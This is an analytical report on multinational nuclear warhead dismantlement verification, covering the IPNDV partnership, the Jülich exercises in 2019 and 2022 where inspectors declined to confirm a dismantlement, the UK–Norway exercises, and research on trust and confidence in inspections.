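In the UK–Norway exercises, every inspector on a team came from the same country, and the two countries had been working together since 2007. A team checking a treaty among many states would be harder to run, because its members might barely know each other and would come both from countries that build warheads and from countries that are not allowed to learn how. IPNDV developed an approach for such teams, and France and Germany tested it at Jülich in September 2019 and again from 4 to 8 April 2022. At the end of the 2022 exercise, the inspectors declined to confirm the dismantlement because the two teams had moved an unsealed container into a room that nobody had searched.

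### Thirty countries, but not Russia or China

IPNDV is a partnership between the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, according to Bieniawski's *Third Plenary of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Advances Discussions*. It began in December 2014 on the principle that countries with and without nuclear weapons should both help work out how to verify disarmament. Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a working paper for the NPT's members, lists 30 partner countries, counting the Holy See, plus the European Union.

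The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Norway, but not Russia or China. If a disarmament treaty included either of those two, that country would have to agree to procedures that other governments had developed, and it might well want to start again.

In the first phase, which lasted until 2017, the partners concentrated on dismantlement, which they considered the most important and most difficult part of disarmament to verify. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022) describes the next phase as extending the ideas from this work to a weapon's whole path through dismantlement and testing them in practice. That phase ran from March 2018 to December 2019 and included five exercises and demonstrations, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. The first Jülich exercise was one of them. The news site CBRNE Central also lists a tabletop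 exercise in Utrecht, a demonstration at Chalk River in Canada of ways to detect weapons-grade material, and a demonstration of ways to detect high explosive. Neither the UK–Norway exercises nor the Jülich ones attempted to detect high explosive.

In the third phase, separate groups studied inspections from the host's side and the inspectors' side. After two years the partners reorganised around an imaginary nuclear-weapon state called Ipindovia. One group worked out how to verify that Ipindovia was reducing its arsenal from 500 warheads to none, and another how to verify that it was staying at 500. Two more groups dealt with general concepts and technology.

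Switzerland and the United States expected this phase to finish at the end of 2025 and hoped to launch a fourth in early 2026. They also asked the 2026 NPT Review Conference to endorse further work on verification. In March 2026 twelve countries without nuclear weapons proposed similar wording in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). They wanted the conference to note IPNDV's contribution and welcome a new Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the UN General Assembly had decided on 1 December 2025 to establish. Their passage on verification does not mention a fourth phase of IPNDV, so it does not show whether one had begun.

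The conference closed on 22 May 2026 without a final document, as IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026) reports. It was the third failure in a row, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The proposed endorsement therefore lapsed with the rest of the text. IPNDV can continue without it, because the partnership does not depend on the conference. The lack of a treaty to work on is a bigger problem. The twelve countries pointed out that the expiry of New START, the last US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, in February 2026 left no legally binding and verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states on the size or deployment of their arsenals.

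### Step eight of fourteen

IPNDV's model divides a warhead's path into 14 steps. The early ones deal with the weapon while it is still whole, and the later ones with its parts. Step eight is the dismantlement, and it is where the inspectors lose sight of the warhead itself. Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* sets out the checks that the Jülich teams practised from this step. (NuDiVe stands for Nuclear Disarmament Verification.)

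| Part of step eight | What inspectors do | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming which item has arrived (8.2) | Check its tags, seals and camera footage, and if necessary measure its radiation | The warhead inside its container |
| Searching the dismantlement area before and after the work (8.3) | Sweep for nuclear material and explosive | Anything the host has covered |
| Taking the warhead apart | Wait outside | All of the work |
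| Controlling what enters and leaves (8.4) | Watch the exits, seal other possible routes, and check staff and containers for radiation | The contents of the declared containers |

The British inspectors used this method in Norway in 2009, and IPNDV's model makes it part of a longer sequence. Those inspectors had complained that custody of the weapon began too late. The model addresses this in theory by documenting the weapon's history before it reaches the plant, but the Jülich exercises tested only the checks around step eight.

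Evaluators of the 2019 exercise suggested that inspectors would not have to apply every check at every step of the longer sequence, because confidence would build up across the whole process. This should save time, but only if the same trick cannot defeat the checks at several steps.

### The 2019 exercise

The organisers used a building at Jülich's institute for nuclear waste management, where staff could safely handle radioactive sources. Some participants played hosts from the fictional state of "Urania", who had to protect information about their warhead. Others played inspectors, who applied checks just before and just after the warhead's imaginary dismantlement. A third group evaluated both. Before the exercise, one of the planners told Swift (*Risky Business*) that they expected the participants to find out how relevant the procedures were and to improve them.

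Sources differ on how many countries took part in the 2019 exercise. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) gives 11, and Niemeyer helped to organise the exercise. *Towards Nuclear Disarmament with Monitoring and Verification* (Jakeem, 2020) includes a photograph supplied by the Jülich centre, with a caption giving 22 participants from 11 countries. But the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 exercise* names 13 countries for 2019: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The figures would match if the count of 11 leaves out France and Germany as organisers, but this is a guess. The figure of 11 is safer to use because it comes from the organisers.

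Niemeyer and colleagues concluded that multilateral verification involving both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states is possible. The exercise shows that people from both groups can carry out a shared procedure, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would catch a determined cheat.

The participants also complained that the written procedures were overcomplicated, that putting up and checking seals took too long, and that inspectors suffered in hot protective suits. The evaluators recommended more flexibility in the procedures.

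### What changed in 2022

The organisers tried to deal with most of these complaints. They also wanted to test more advanced equipment, partly because of the evaluators' comments and partly because of a 2019 measurement campaign in Belgium.

| In 2019 | Change for 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long written procedures | A one-page flow chart and a checklist, the "Step guide"; team leaders could agree to alter the steps | The checklist contradicted the procedures on staffing, and players improvised at critical moments |
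| One of the first inspections at the site | A later inspection, with the cameras, the radiation portal and some seals already in place | Sealing still took a long time |
| Mostly simple instruments | A gamma camera, a radiation template, an electronic seal and digital fingerprints for files | Inspectors valued the new instruments, but the computer for the electronic seal failed |
| The opening day counted as part of the game | Players trained out of character and could ask questions freely | Many still did not know the procedures well enough |

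The pandemic made it harder to prepare for the 2022 exercise. For the 2019 exercise, the players met during IPNDV gatherings, worked out a strategy and went through the documents together the day before. In 2022 the teams could not meet in person beforehand, and changing travel rules forced late replacements. Some equipment arrived too late for a dry run.

Ipindovia replaced Urania, with a new flag and map but the same arsenal of 1,000 warheads. It had 900 deployed on bombs, missiles and submarines, and 100 at its main weapons site. A treaty required it to cut its arsenal to 500 and admit a multinational inspection body with members from states with and without nuclear weapons. The host team played a government that had received such inspectors before and wanted to show its good standing.

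Experts from 11 countries took part. Four of the six inspectors had little or no verification experience. At least four people played the hosts, with support from six equipment specialists, two each from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and Germany's radiation protection office. The four evaluators came from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden.

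In place of a pit, the organisers used a solution containing californium-252 and barium-133 that imitated roughly 50 grams of plutonium. It was a better substitute than the cobalt-60 in the Odin bomb because californium emits neutrons, which the neutron detectors could detect. Californium-252 loses half its activity in about 2.6 years, so by April 2022 the source would have emitted only about half as many neutrons as in 2019. The German Federal Foreign Office and French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs call the source's loss of strength over that period slight, which is true of its gamma rays but not its neutrons.

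The surrogate still tested only part of the problem. The organisers left out explosives because the building was unsuitable for them, and assumed that staff had removed the explosive beforehand. The radiation portal could detect 50 grams or more of plutonium if it was lightly shielded. An unshielded pit weighing several kilograms would be easier to detect, but a cheating host would shield it.

### Three rooms and a corridor

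The inspection took place in an equipment room, a measurement room, a dismantlement room and the corridor beside them. The inspectors' office was outside this controlled area. The two teams stayed in character for most of the week. They slept in separate hotels and ate lunch in the same place, at separate tables.

As in the later UK–Norway exercise, the hosts operated the equipment while the inspectors directed and watched them. The procedures divided each task into numbered stages, with columns for what each side did, the equipment needed, what might go wrong and how to respond.

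Inspectors went through a dozen stages to enter the rooms. Hosts checked each inspector's identity, issued a radiation badge and dressed the inspector in a suit taped to the gloves and overshoes. At least one host then escorted each inspector. On the way out, hosts cut the suit off with scissors, threw it away and supervised the inspector's hand-washing. They did this partly to stop anyone from carrying out a swipe sample, a smear of dust that a laboratory could analyse. A few particles might reveal the composition of the material, which an information barrier is designed to hide.

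Five cameras covered the area and one another. Hosts put adhesive seals on equipment boxes, doors and possible escape routes, and everyone and everything leaving had to pass through the radiation portal. The tools were familiar, but three of the additions addressed weaknesses that the British and Norwegian teams had encountered.

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compares an item's radiation with a template, a reading taken earlier from an item both sides accept. Any weapons-grade plutonium could pass the UK–Norway barrier, but to pass TRIS a substitute would have to reproduce the original item's radiation closely enough to match the template, which should be harder. TRIS does not solve the initialisation problem, because if the template were taken from a fake, that fake would keep passing.

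The electronic seal closed a container with a loop of optical fibre and, unlike an adhesive seal, recorded when anyone opened it and for how long.

The digital fingerprints protected the inspectors' photographs and camera footage. A program turned each batch of files into a short code, called a hash, which would change if anyone altered the files. A host ran the program while an inspector watched, and the inspectors logged the code and read it to their office. When the files arrived, the office ran the program again and compared the codes. A mismatch would reveal that the hosts had altered files on the way, and a logged code with no matching files would reveal that they had withheld some. The check could not show that the camera had recorded accurately.

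Trustworthy data procedures were useful only if people followed them. At one point the inspectors asked the hosts to transfer files on a storage device the inspectors had brought in, and the hosts plugged it into the inspection terminal. The German and French foreign ministries call this a serious breach because nobody had checked what else was on the device.

### One inspector or two

The first serious dispute was about staffing. The full procedures allowed two inspectors for certain tasks, including checking seals, but the new checklist allowed only one. On the first day, the inspectors asked for more people and for permission to do some tasks at the same time. They pointed out that the hosts had allowed this during the previous inspection in the scenario. The hosts refused an extra inspector on security grounds.

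The inspectors raised it again the next morning as a safety issue. People were overheating in the suits and becoming dizzy, and the slow pace threatened the schedule. The hosts offered one of their own staff as a "float" to look after the inspector's health and act as a second pair of eyes. The inspectors reasonably rejected this, because a host could not support an inspector's account in a dispute with the hosts. The two sides settled on having both a floating host and a floating inspector. The floating inspector could watch colleagues and give an opinion when asked, but could not carry out checks.

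The hosts, for their part, complained that having more people in the rooms made it harder to make sure that nothing unwanted was happening. They also insisted that they alone could decide how many hosts to send in, although the procedures set limits for both sides. The inspectors counted as many as six hosts around a single inspector.

Some of those six were equipment specialists. They wore the hosts' red shirts and sometimes guarded inspectors or carried equipment, so the inspectors could not tell which role each person had. The evaluators thought a real inspectorate would never send anyone in alone. The safety argument succeeded after the argument about evidence had failed, which suggests that inspectors can use safety rules to win concessions, just as hosts can use them to restrict access.

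### The unsealed container

The most important work took place on Thursday 7 April:

1. The teams searched the dismantlement and measurement rooms.
2. The hosts brought in the warhead in its container, and TRIS confirmed that it matched the stored template.
3. The hosts moved it to the dismantlement room and notionally took it apart.
4. They sealed the empty warhead container and the container for non-nuclear parts, then took both out through the portal, which did not sound an alarm.
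5. They sealed the container holding the nuclear material.
6. TRIS recorded a new template of that container, and the hosts took it out of the building.

The procedures required the hosts to seal the nuclear material first, in the dismantlement room, before moving any container. The teams had instead agreed to deal with the other containers first. A host then proposed sealing the nuclear material in the equipment room, and the only inspector involved agreed without consulting the team leader. The container was still unsealed and open to interference when it went into that room, which nobody had swept for radiation or checked for hidden exits.

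The hosts later explained that they had misunderstood the equipment and thought the seal needed the one laptop connected to the camera system, which had to stay where it was. According to the inspectors' report, the hosts had kept the inspectors out of the dismantlement room for security reasons, and they had been prepared to use the measurement room, which the teams had already searched. According to the organisers' account, however, the inspectors returned to the dismantlement room after the work.

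The two teams also disagreed about whether the container was then left unattended. The hosts maintained that at least one inspector could always see it. The inspectors reviewed the footage and reported that it had stood alone for a while as their colleague and several hosts talked in the corridor. During that time a host came in, searched through a box of equipment and left. He did not approach the container then, but later leaned over it while the inspector was busy with the seal.

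A second inspector arrived, sent most of the hosts out and brought in someone to replace the first inspector. The only camera with a view of the container then went blank for about 20 minutes. The organisers describe a shorter fault, lasting a few minutes, during which one of the room's two cameras still worked. But a camera without a view of the container would have been little help.

The seal itself was also in doubt. Its computer was an employee's own laptop, which nobody had checked or kept under seal. When the laptop failed, the hosts brought in another unchecked one, which showed the seal as closed. The evaluators objected that the first laptop could have put malicious code into the seal, and that the replacement might have repeated a false result.

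On Friday the inspectors told the hosts that they could not determine with confidence whether anyone had diverted nuclear material, but they did not accuse the hosts of cheating. The hosts accepted part of the blame for the mistake but insisted that no diversion could have happened. They hoped the treaty's governing body would overrule the inspectors.

The inspectors had a good technical case. The new TRIS template could not help them, because it recorded whatever was in the container after the gap. It would show whether someone changed the contents later, but there was no earlier reading of the separated nuclear material to compare it with. A little material could also have been hidden on the cart under the container, and the portal could not have distinguished it from the radiation coming from the container. By the time the inspectors realised this, the container and the cart had left the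 building.

The inspectors could still have searched the equipment room, but an empty room would not have proved that nothing had left it through an unsealed route. The two inspectors who had watched the container during the camera failure could vouch for that period, but their own team would not rely on their word alone, because they might have been distracted, threatened or bribed. Under such a strict standard, a single camera fault at the wrong moment can prevent an honest host from proving its case.

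The failures that decided the outcome came from the players and the equipment. The organisers had not planned them as a test of the inspectors, although they had written responses to foreseeable problems into the procedures.

### What the evaluators blamed

The evaluators thought IPNDV's basic concepts were sound and blamed most of the failure on poor preparation. The organisers had expected both teams to study the procedures beforehand, but many players had not, and two of the four hosts who answered a survey called themselves novices. A checklist works well for people who already know the full procedure, but these players used theirs in place of it.

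Poor communication then let a small mistake become a large one. The inspectors' telephone did not work at first, and later some hosts let inspectors speak directly to the inspection leader while others relayed their messages. The hosts had trouble with their walkie-talkies and switched to WhatsApp, which they admitted made them less open than they wanted to be. The inspection leader also gave her team wide freedom to make decisions in the controlled area. The evaluators thought nobody there should change a procedure without approval from the command room.

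The organisers were right about the container, but they acknowledged that their remedy would bring back some of the rigidity that players had disliked in 2019. Their account suggests a way to reduce this tension, because they noticed that some mistakes matter more than others. The teams can usually repeat a bad sweep of a room, but they cannot go back and watch an unsealed container that has already left their sight. They could therefore keep some freedom over routine checks and require both leaders to approve any change to how the warhead and its nuclear material are moved or sealed.

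The evaluators also recommended a controller, an organiser with authority to intervene when the game went wrong. A controller could have declared the replacement laptop genuine and rescued the exercise, but nobody can do that in a real inspection. The organisers suggested that more intervention might have made the exercise "a full success", though it would also have hidden how easily the chain of custody could break.

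Seals again took far more time than they were worth. Inspectors sealed every possible escape route because nobody had told them how big the diverted object might be. The evaluators proposed briefing inspectors on the object's general characteristics. At a real plant those characteristics might be secret, and British hosts had refused to discuss dimensions freely in 2010. A host could instead agree with inspectors to seal only openings above a certain size, set well below the size of the real part. This would save some time without revealing the part's dimensions, although a host could still cut the material into pieces small enough to fit through the unsealed openings.

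The most worrying finding, which received less attention than the container, was that the teams had not kept TRIS under continuous watch. Its parts had also come so loose in transit that the Sandia specialists had to reassemble it. The evaluators warned that a lapse in custody of the instrument could make "all future disarmament" fake. An altered template or instrument could lead inspectors to accept one false warhead after another, whereas a diverted pit affects only one dismantlement. Any system that relies on the same trusted reference for many inspections faces this danger.

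### A team with different rights to know

Using a mixed team addresses the objection that the armed states would be judging one another, and may also make a refusal harder to dismiss. If a team from one rival country had refused to confirm Ipindovia's warhead dismantlement, the hosts could have blamed hostility. They would find that harder with a team from several countries that praised their cooperation in the same report.

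Mixing nationalities also brings together different experience. Someone from a country with warheads might recognise an odd step in the work, while someone who has inspected civilian nuclear plants would know more about seals and records. But a broad membership does not guarantee these skills. Two-thirds of the inspectors in 2022 had little background in verification, and a smaller team of experienced people might have questioned the move to the equipment room.

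The NPT makes it difficult to use the expertise the team does have. An American, British or French inspector may know enough about weapons to see why a covered tool or an unusual container is suspicious. Explaining why to a colleague from a non-nuclear-weapon state could reveal design information, which Article I forbids. The colleague would have to sign a conclusion based partly on reasoning they were not allowed to hear. The inspectors could avoid this by basing their report only on evidence that all of them may see, but they would lose some of the benefit of having weapons experts on the team.

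Weapons experts on the inspection team raise the risk for the host. An expert could learn a great deal from a glimpse that means nothing to most visitors, so the host has to decide what to cover with the best-informed inspector in mind. It also has to worry about an inspector from a rival nuclear power who wants military secrets for that country's own use. The multinational team may therefore get less access than its least knowledgeable members could safely be given alone.

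Language adds to these problems, though the Jülich exercises did not show by how much. The evaluators found that protective suits made communication harder, hosts often could not make out the inspectors' instructions, and crowded rooms made everyone harder to hear. These conditions are worse for people working in a second language. The evaluators' published questions for the players did not cover language, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of bad telephones and noise. The checklist let both sides point to a numbered step, which helped. The disagreement over one inspector or two shows that the numbers have to be the same in every document.

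### Four tests of what the UK–Norway exercises left out

In September 2019, the same month as the first Jülich exercise, Belgium's nuclear research centre, SCK CEN, hosted an IPNDV campaign at Mol. *Technology Exercise to Investigate Performance of Measurement Methods* reports that the campaign ran from 9 to 26 September and tested and compared techniques for measuring nuclear material. The UK–Norway work offered no such comparison because the partners had developed and tested a single design. *Results of the SCK CEN exercise for disarmament verification* describes the test material as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides made for reactors, with up to 14 per cent plutonium. Its composition was well known, so the teams could check their readings against it. But reactor fuel differs from a plutonium pit in composition and shape, so a technique that ranked highly at Mol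 might do less well on a warhead.

The American and British exercise of 2010–2011, which used the "Room-within-a-Room", tested whether teams could follow real nuclear material through a complete dismantlement. The real material made it a much better test of the instruments than the Norwegian exercise, which used a cobalt source. It was a weaker test of managed access between unequal partners, because the two governments could already exchange classified information.

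LETTERPRESS, the four-nation exercise at RAF Honington in 2017, tested whether two states with nuclear weapons and two without could work together on monitoring at a military base. The UK–Norway exercises had involved one of each kind of state and had not used a base. But Honington no longer held nuclear weapons, so its staff did not have to protect live ones while inspectors were on site.

In 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried to verify that a site contained no nuclear weapons. Open Nuclear Network's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* describes the simulated inspection, held at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland with support from the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss governments. In the scenario, states had agreed to remove nuclear weapons from bases that kept the aircraft or missiles to deliver them. UNIDIR based its procedures on earlier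 arms control agreements, and the organisers bought commercial satellite images for monitoring. The UK–Norway inspectors had also searched rooms for stray nuclear material, but only to support their account of one declared bomb. Proving absence avoids the hardest secrecy problem, because a host that is telling the truth has no warhead on the site to hide. But the search is larger, because inspectors have to consider every place where a weapon would fit. The host may also have other military equipment there that it wants to keep covered.

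## What the inspectors could and could not conclude

At the end of the June 2009 visit, Luvania's inspectors wrote a report and gave it to Torland for comment. They stated with high confidence that the objects Torland had declared to be the Odin bomb and its containers had moved through the declared dismantlement process. They did not state that the bomb was an Odin, or even a nuclear weapon. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that none of the inspectors' checks could have confirmed either.

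The inspectors gave three reasons for their confidence. They had been able to use every technique they thought necessary for an unbroken chain of custody, the information barrier had shown a green light all four times, and Torland's cooperation had been "exemplary". The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because using a technique does not guarantee that it works, as the peeling seals had shown.

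Other judgements of the same visit were more cautious. Cliff and colleagues, writing for the independent observer VERTIC, concluded that the team could have only "some confidence" that the warhead had been dismantled. Norway and the United Kingdom, the organisers, thought a high-confidence chain of custody should be possible once the technology was good enough. Torland agreed in its reply that identifying the Odin would take better measurements.

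The 1997 American study defined "transparency" as measures that give confidence that a declared activity is taking place, and "verification" as measures that confirm it. By those definitions, the inspectors in Norway achieved transparency.

### Whether the box held a warhead

Participants in the UK-Norway Initiative's December 2011 workshop defined the initialisation problem with a question. If a host tells inspectors there is a warhead in a box, how can they be sure it is "really a warhead in a box"?

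The Norwegian study group that reviewed earlier British research had described two ways for a host to exploit the problem. The host could remove some of the nuclear material before the first check, leaving what the group called a defect, or present a "spoof", an object built to give off similar radiation. A host could also combine the two by emptying a real warhead and adding parts to disguise the loss. The group asked how large a defect the checks had to detect. The 2009 inspectors could not answer this because their barrier had no mass threshold.

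The inspectors tried to make up for this with paperwork. Torland gave them redacted documents containing a short history of the bomb, with a serial number, dates and signatures. Other documents listed dimensions and serial numbers that the inspectors could compare with the item. A match showed that the documents described that item, but a host capable of building a convincing fake could also forge its serial number and history. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that documents have limited value unless measurements and other evidence support them.

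A larger set of records would be harder to forge. A false history for one bomb might take an afternoon. False histories for ten bombs would take far more work and leave more chances for a mistake, because they would also have to agree with decades of transport, maintenance and storage records from several sites. Redaction weakens this check, because a host is most likely to black out the places, dates and names that inspectors would need to compare records.

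Earlier custody would give inspectors evidence that does not depend on documents. Delegates at the 2011 workshop thought inspectors were more likely to gain enough confidence if a treaty covered more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement.

Measuring more attributes would also help. Norway and the United Kingdom planned to add a mass threshold and a test of the plutonium's grade, and they later added the grade test. A mass threshold would detect a large defect but not a small one. Suppose a pit contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the agreed threshold is 2 kilograms, because the host will not reveal the true figure. The host could remove nearly half of the plutonium and still pass. Moving the threshold closer to 4 kilograms would detect smaller defects but reveal more about the design.

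Passing all three tests, for the presence, grade and mass of plutonium, does not prove that an item is a bomb, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the threshold mass would also pass. A host that substituted such a lump for a bomb would have to give up the plutonium, since the item ends up in a monitored store. This would be a serious loss for a country whose only weapons-grade plutonium was in its ten bombs, but not for one with tonnes to spare. The value of the tests therefore depends partly on how much plutonium the host has elsewhere, which Torland's declaration about its Odin bombs did not cover.

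Inspectors who compare warheads with a trusted reference item, as was done with TRIS at Jülich, still have to establish that the reference item is a real warhead. But they have to do this only once for each type, so they can put much more effort into it, for example by choosing the item themselves from deployed missiles. They could also compare all ten Odins with one another. This would expose a single fake from Torland if it differed measurably from the rest, but it would not expose ten identical fakes.

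These remedies work better together, because a host would have to defeat all of them with the same object. None closes the gap completely. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the information barrier could only show that an item's measured attributes were consistent with a nuclear weapon. They also said it was unclear what role a non-nuclear-weapon state could play in solving the initialisation problem, although they thought such a state could contribute to the chain of custody.

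### Trust and confidence

After the three exercises, the partners were still unsure what "high confidence" meant when the host controlled what the inspectors saw, how anyone could measure it, and how much would be enough. They took these questions to researchers at King's College London.

In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom explained how the King's team defined confidence and trust. Confidence is what someone knows to be true, a judgement based on evidence, while trust is what someone believes to be true, and consists of positive expectations about another party's motives and intentions towards them. Either can exist without the other, since a government may trust its neighbour completely but have almost no ability to detect a change in its behaviour, or distrust it deeply but be sure of catching any violation. Norway and the United Kingdom wanted verification to produce high confidence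 whatever the level of trust.

Probability gives a rough way to separate the two. Before an inspection, a government has some opinion about whether the host would present a genuine warhead, and much of that opinion is trust. The checks should change the opinion according to how much more often a genuine item would pass them than a fake. In odds form:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance a genuine item passes ÷ chance a fake passes).

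The table uses invented figures and assumes that a genuine item always passes.

| Belief before the check that the item is genuine | After a check that every fake passes | After a check that one fake in ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

In the middle column, the trusting government is 90 per cent confident both before and after the check. In the last column, the check raises the suspicious government's confidence to slightly above the 90 per cent at which the trusting one started. The 2009 checks were closer to the middle column in their ability to detect a good fake.

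### The King's College London exercises

The King's team needed to watch inspectors form their judgements, so the partners worked with the team to design student exercises, which were held in Norway from 2013. Six had taken place by April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Reistad counted eight by November 2016.

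The students attended lectures on warhead verification and received background papers and a mission briefing. The organisers defined the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures and the managed access rules in advance, so that uncertainty about the game would not affect the results. The researchers controlled the technical information relevant to confidence and the human factors relevant to trust, and observed how these affected the students' overall assessment. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and feedback during play.

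*Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes a scenario in which an emergency had cut off the surveillance cameras at an installation that stored nuclear weapon components. The students had to establish that nothing illegal had happened during the blackout and that every component was where it should be. They also negotiated with the installation's operators, played by British and Norwegian experts. The scenario suits a study of trust because the host has an innocent explanation for a gap in the evidence, and the inspectors have to decide how far to accept it. The inspectors at Jülich faced a similar gap in 2022 and declined to confirm the dismantlement.

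The team discussed themes from six simulations in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016). They argued that the need to protect secrets probably makes complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to reach. In *Trust and the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2017), Elbahtimy, Bowen and Moran presented further findings from what they called a two-year project. Bowen and three co-authors published a book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, in 2018.

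The book argues that inspectors always work with considerable uncertainty, so their perceptions of the host's intentions can influence the outcome. It therefore disputes the idea that verification is a dispassionate scientific process. Brunts (2020), who reviewed the book for the academic network H-Net, thought the simulations supported its conclusions. He described a gap between what inspectors can observe and what they have to accept without observing, and suggested that it might matter much more in real inspections. He warned that negotiators who ignored human factors could easily undermine the whole disarmament process.

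The study suggests that inspection reports reflect more than the evidence. But its data were qualitative, so it can better show how trust enters a judgement than how much trust influenced any particular one. Six simulations are also too few to separate the effect of a host's manner from differences between groups of students. The research was not entirely independent of the programme that prompted it, either. Keir Allen of AWE and Ole Reistad of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, both partners in the Initiative, co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Elbahtimy had co-written VERTIC's report on the Initiative.

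### What a friendly host adds

The inspectors had a cooperative host in June 2009 and reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. In December 2010 the host was uncooperative, and they left unsure how the building they had visited fitted into that process and without a suitable strategy for inspecting it.

Much of the low confidence in 2010 was justified, because the inspectors were refused information they would have needed however they felt about their hosts. The high confidence of 2009 is harder to defend. The inspectors listed Torland's exemplary cooperation among the grounds for their finding, and Cliff and colleagues confirm that the hosts' openness contributed to it. Some of that openness produced evidence by letting the inspectors carry out their checks. But they would probably have written a less confident report if a surly host had allowed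 the same checks, so some of their confidence seems to have come from trust.

Norway and the United Kingdom were not entirely consistent about trust. In 2015 they listed a host's active help among the things that built the inspectors' confidence, but they also warned that a party could mistake the trust it had built up for confidence in the process. The one legitimate use they saw for familiarity was that inspectors who know how a host normally behaves, and how a site normally runs, may notice when something changes. The method needs a lot of background information from the host, and aims to show that the declaration is the only plausible explanation for what the inspectors have seen. The 2009 evidence did not meet that standard, since a good fake would have explained it equally well.

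The Federation of American Scientists writes that verified dismantlement depends on the participants' good faith as well as on technology, which seems realistic. But if inspectors factor that good faith into their findings, their government cannot tell how much of their "high confidence" came from the seals and how much from getting along with the hosts. They would do better to report what they checked and what they could not rule out, and let the government decide whether it trusts the host enough to accept the remaining doubt. The 2009 inspectors partly did this when they asked for more measurements and more evidence of the bomb's origin.

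### Objections to mock inspections

Delegates at the 2011 workshop found the scenario realistic compared with inspection regimes they had experienced, but said an actual regime might be more hostile. The United Kingdom and Norway are NATO allies, and the slides by Reistad and colleagues list a "mutual will to succeed" among the exercise's assumptions. The delegates thought the Norwegians' excellent English had also helped, and warned that people of other cultures, backgrounds and personalities might produce different results.

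The wish to succeed can also affect what inspectors conclude. Delegates noted that both sides have an incentive to make an inspection work, because failure would reflect badly on the whole process. An inspector who shares that incentive has a reason to overlook small irregularities. The British players in 2008 felt the opposite pressure, because Luvania's reputation would suffer badly if Torland turned out to have fooled them. But Luvania was fictional and had no real reputation to lose, while the British and Norwegian governments were preparing to present their joint work to the NPT's members.

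Many of the controls, such as the camera surveillance, were specified but not carried out. The same was true of the authentication, certification and custody of inspection equipment, which Norway and the United Kingdom called "vital elements" of verification. A host that wanted to cheat could well have exploited these gaps first.

The hosts also had no real secrets to lose. Cliff and colleagues explain that the Norwegian players did not know which parts of a real dismantlement were most sensitive, so they protected whatever they thought most worth protecting. Their mistakes could not reveal a real design secret, which a host cannot take back once an inspector has seen it. Hosts who faced that risk would probably have allowed less access, so the 2009 exercise may be a poor guide to the access inspectors could expect in practice.

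The lack of cheating matters most for the inspectors' conclusions. Norway and the United Kingdom identified several opportunities for the hosts to divert material or fake a result. They argued that the hosts could not have predicted these opportunities and were unlikely to get them again, and asked whether a host would risk using them. This argument is reasonable for a lapse in escorting, but much weaker for the covers over the dismantlement tools, which the hosts chose themselves and could have planned around for months.

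The two governments also wrote that any discussion of confidence or trust ideally needed some way to measure them. They had no such measure, largely because nobody had tried to cheat. Putting a number on confidence requires knowing how often the checks would catch a fake or a diversion, and an exercise can show this only if someone attempts some. The American organisers of Field Test 34 could give such a number because they had included fake weapons.

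### The organisers' replies

The organisers defend the exercises partly by saying that they were attempting something more modest. The partners' three stated objectives were to create scenarios with no risk of proliferation, to help nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states understand each other's difficulties, and to promote discussion of how a non-nuclear-weapon state could take part. They also said the exercises were never meant to solve the initialisation problem. Cliff and colleagues add that nobody was supposed to win or lose, and that the players were free to try ideas and find out which failed.

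Cliff and colleagues also report that Britain chiefly wanted non-nuclear-weapon states to understand how complicated warhead dismantlement is, and regarded workable inspection procedures as "a bonus rather than a critically important objective". A sceptic could see this as a convenient aim for a nuclear-armed government, since countries that appreciate the difficulties may be more patient about disarmament. But the partners also built a working instrument and published many of the weaknesses they found. Still, an exercise that achieves this aim can teach both sides a great deal about the problem without showing whether the procedures would catch a cheat.

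The organisers also maintained that practice reveals things that planning does not. The inspectors said it was easy to lose perspective when working only in a laboratory, and they learned in the field that seals could peel and that some vehicles could not be sealed. A procedure that fails when everyone wants it to work will not do better with a hostile host, so mock inspections can expose flaws even when all the players are friendly. Success in such an exercise is much weaker evidence that the procedure would survive deliberate interference.

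Some later work responded to specific objections. In 2010 the partners role-played security seriously, and the King's exercises brought in students from other countries, including Russia, and studied confidence directly. In 2011 the partners promised to develop procedures for deploying the information barrier in a way both sides could trust, and to study other inspection regimes. In 2016 Reistad still described managed access and disarmament verification technology as "scientifically unexplored".

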